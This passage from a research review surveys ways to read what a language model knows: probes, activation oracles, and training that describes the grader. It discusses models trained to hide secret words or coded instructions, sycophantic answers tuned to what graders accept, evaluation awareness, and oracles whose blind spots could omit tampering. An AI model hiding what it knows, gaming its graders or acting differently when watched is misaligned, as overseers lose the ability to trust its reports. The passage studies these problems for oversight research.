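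Several of the prompts are also ambiguous. One example is "Does Bob think that" followed by the claim that a certain city is in the northern hemisphere. A model that answers with Bob's mistake has answered that question correctly. Its output is untruthful only if we take the question to be about the city. This is the choice between the "honest but fooled" and "obliging" readings of a reporter, and the wording of these prompts favours the obliging one.

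### When a probed state counts as a belief

Reading information off a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, and philosophers have proposed stricter conditions for a state to represent something or count as a belief.

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives three conditions for a pattern of activity to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Researchers can test for use by removing the information and seeing whether performance suffers. They can test for misrepresentation by changing the pattern to indicate something false and seeing whether the system behaves as if it were true. The edits to Othello-GPT's board are a test of this second kind.

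The quirky models show why we need a separate test of whether a model uses the direction a probe finds. On the hard questions with Bob, a simple probe using logistic regression, a standard way to separate two groups, recovered 68% of the gap. Another simple probe, which took the difference between the average activations for true and false examples, recovered 69%. But when Mallen and colleagues altered the activations along each probe's direction, the second probe's direction affected the output far more.

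In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) set four conditions for a model's internal state to count as something more like belief. The state should be accurate on subjects the model can be expected to know about, and coherent, so that the model doesn't accept both a statement and its negation. It should also work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it. Farquhar and colleagues report that, in earlier work, the same two philosophers found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency can't guarantee that a probe has found truth.

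These conditions exclude the probe for "Banana" and "Shed", which has nothing to do with accuracy. They don't exclude a good model of human belief as easily. In the vault's easy cases, the predictor's state representing what people will believe is accurate about the diamond. It is also coherent, it could work the same way for diamonds, thieves and cameras, and the predictor may use it to forecast what the owner will say. Developers would still need cases where people are wrong, or interventions on the predictor's states, to tell it apart from the predictor's own belief about the diamond.

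### Asking questions about activations

Unlike a probe, which answers a single question, the reporter in the vault answers any question in ordinary language. Since 2024, researchers have trained language models that come closer to this. In a task called LatentQA, a language model receives another model's activations and a question about them, and is trained to answer it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks than earlier researchers had. Their oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model whose activations it will describe.

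The question to the oracle contains a row of placeholders. At each placeholder, the researchers add a vector v from the target to the oracle's own activation h at an early layer:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors, so the added vector always has the same length as the original activation.

The oracle trained on about a million examples. Some asked about the target's instructions, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. Most of the rest asked for the words just before or after the text that had produced the activations. Researchers can make any number of examples of this last kind from ordinary unlabeled documents, but training on them rewards the oracle for recovering text.

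Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. Some models played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle read the activations from a conversation that didn't reveal the word and named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than a method that used only prompts, which had the model complete a message beginning with words like "The secret is".

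When the oracle names the word, its answer follows the target's state and not what a reader of the conversation would believe, because the reader couldn't have known the word. But a model's own secret is an unusual kind of fact, because the model can hardly be mistaken about which word it is hiding, so the test can't separate the model's state from the truth. The secrets also differ from the predictor's knowledge of the diamond, because the models didn't acquire them by learning about the outside world.

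### The describer's own knowledge

Since an oracle is a language model, it may answer from what it already knows. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* by giving the describing model the target's input text without the activations. On six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3 averaged 64% correct from the text alone. A version trained on LatentQA and given the activations also averaged 64%. Ministral averaged 68% from the text alone, compared with 61% for its LatentQA-trained version with activations.

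They also trained a network to reconstruct the input text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. On most of the tasks, this did about as well as describing the activations directly. The describer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and inferring the answer from it, as the human simulator does with the predicted video.

To rule this out, Li and colleagues invented people and taught only the target about them. In one version, each person's attributes fit the associations of their name, so a reader might guess that someone with a Spanish name comes from Spain. Another version shuffled the attributes, and a third used made-up countries, foods and games. The scores for naming a person's country were:

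| Version | Describer with activations | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| attributes fit the name | 72% | 36% |
| attributes shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| attributes made up | 0% | 0% |

The difference in the first row may be partly due to answer length, because the researchers cut every answer off after about 20 tokens and only the describer had learned to give short answers. In the other two rows, the describer conveyed almost nothing that only the target knew. With shuffled attributes, it scored higher against the original, unshuffled answers than against the ones the target had learned.

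Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, so that the describer had learned about the invented people and the target hadn't. A faithful describer would get nothing right, because the target's activations held no information about them. The actual describer named between 12% and 45% of the attributes correctly, depending on the question.

These results favour the view that the reporter outputs what a well-informed human reader would conclude from the text. But the experiments used fairly small models, with about 8 billion parameters, and the describers had been trained on a narrow set of tasks.

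Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their broader training. Their oracles had learned nothing about the invented people, so they could do better than guessing only by using the target's activations. For three openly available models, accuracy on open questions was about 14%, compared with about 5% for a describer without special training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. So oracles can sometimes report what only the target has learned, but they usually fail. The targets may be part of the reason, because they answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly when asked directly, but did little better than chance when the same questions called for "Yes" or "No".

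### When an oracle's silence means little

An owner who asks an oracle about tampering needs to know how to interpret an answer that mentions none. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations represent from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles whose further training leaves them with blind spots for particular concepts. Such an oracle could describe everything else in the room and omit the theft, even if the target represented it clearly.

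Oracles also tend to answer when they should say they don't know. Karvonen and colleagues report that theirs often guessed wrong because nothing in training had taught them to express uncertainty. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), researchers who tried oracles for the Qwen3 models on safety tasks found about half of the free-form answers too generic to check. Another group reduced false answers by asking several times and keeping only answers that agreed often enough. This would help against random errors but not against a human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer every time.

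Researchers have nevertheless begun to use oracles for questions whose answers nobody can label directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses one to find out whether a model believes that it is in an evaluation or in ordinary use. The two options are given in both orders, in case the oracle tends to pick the last one mentioned. The oracle's answer could reflect what the model has concluded, or what any reader would conclude from a prompt that looks like a test. Li and colleagues' comparison with text alone would help to distinguish these explanations.

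Newer oracles may also report what a model will say instead of what it knows. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle that reads every layer of the target model. In a quarter of its training examples, the oracle must predict the target's next response or next step of reasoning. This training may make the oracle more likely to follow the target's output, as Mallen and colleagues' probes on later layers sometimes did, and so to give wrong answers when that output is false.

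### Telling the model about its grader

All these methods add a reporter to a finished model, whereas *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* changes how developers train the model's own answers. Because a model may learn to give answers its graders will accept, each training prompt describes the person or system that will grade the answer, including that grader's faults. After training, developers describe a grader without those faults and hope that the model answers accordingly.

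In one experiment, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters learned to write about politics from articles with a strong or moderate slant. Each training prompt described the article's slant. The researchers then asked the model for an unbiased perspective, which hadn't occurred in training. An automated judge rated 64.8% of its paired responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the slant descriptions were removed from training and 49.4% when they were shuffled among the articles.

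The model scored 82.0% before this training, so the method undid only part of the harm from the slanted articles. The judge was also closely related to the model that wrote them. The model learned to suit a different described reader, and this result fits the human-belief reading best because even-handedness isn't a hidden fact about the world.

The other experiment has right answers. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition, and a model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, says whether it is correct. Each prompt states how easily the grader is swayed, as a percentage. During training this ranged from 33% to 100%, and for the test the researchers set it to 0%. The results, averaged over nine runs, were:

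| Training | Wrong sums accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no description of the grader | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The nine runs behind this average differed only in their random seed. Six learned to use the description, and the other three kept agreeing with users much as the original model did.

The answers in this experiment moved towards the correct sum, but that was also what the model had worked out and what any careful person would believe, since everyone can add 3 and 4. The rewards also gave the model more help than the vault's developers could. If a user said that 3 + 4 was 8, the reward for calling this incorrect was always 1. The reward for agreeing depended on the grader, and was 0.5 at 33%, 1 at about 67% and 1.5 at 100%. So for roughly half of the training range, calling the sum incorrect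 already got a higher reward than agreeing, and the model could tell when from the description, so the test at 0% only extended that pattern.

Developers could do the same in the vault by describing graders according to what they can see, from someone with one blurred camera to someone with every sensor and a team of engineers. They could then ask for the answer that would satisfy a grader who misses nothing. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* acknowledges that a model might interpret such a description as referring to real evaluations, and discount one that seems impossible. The breaker's reply to better-informed labellers also applies here, because a reporter could simulate the best-informed grader described and still miss a fake that no grader could detect.
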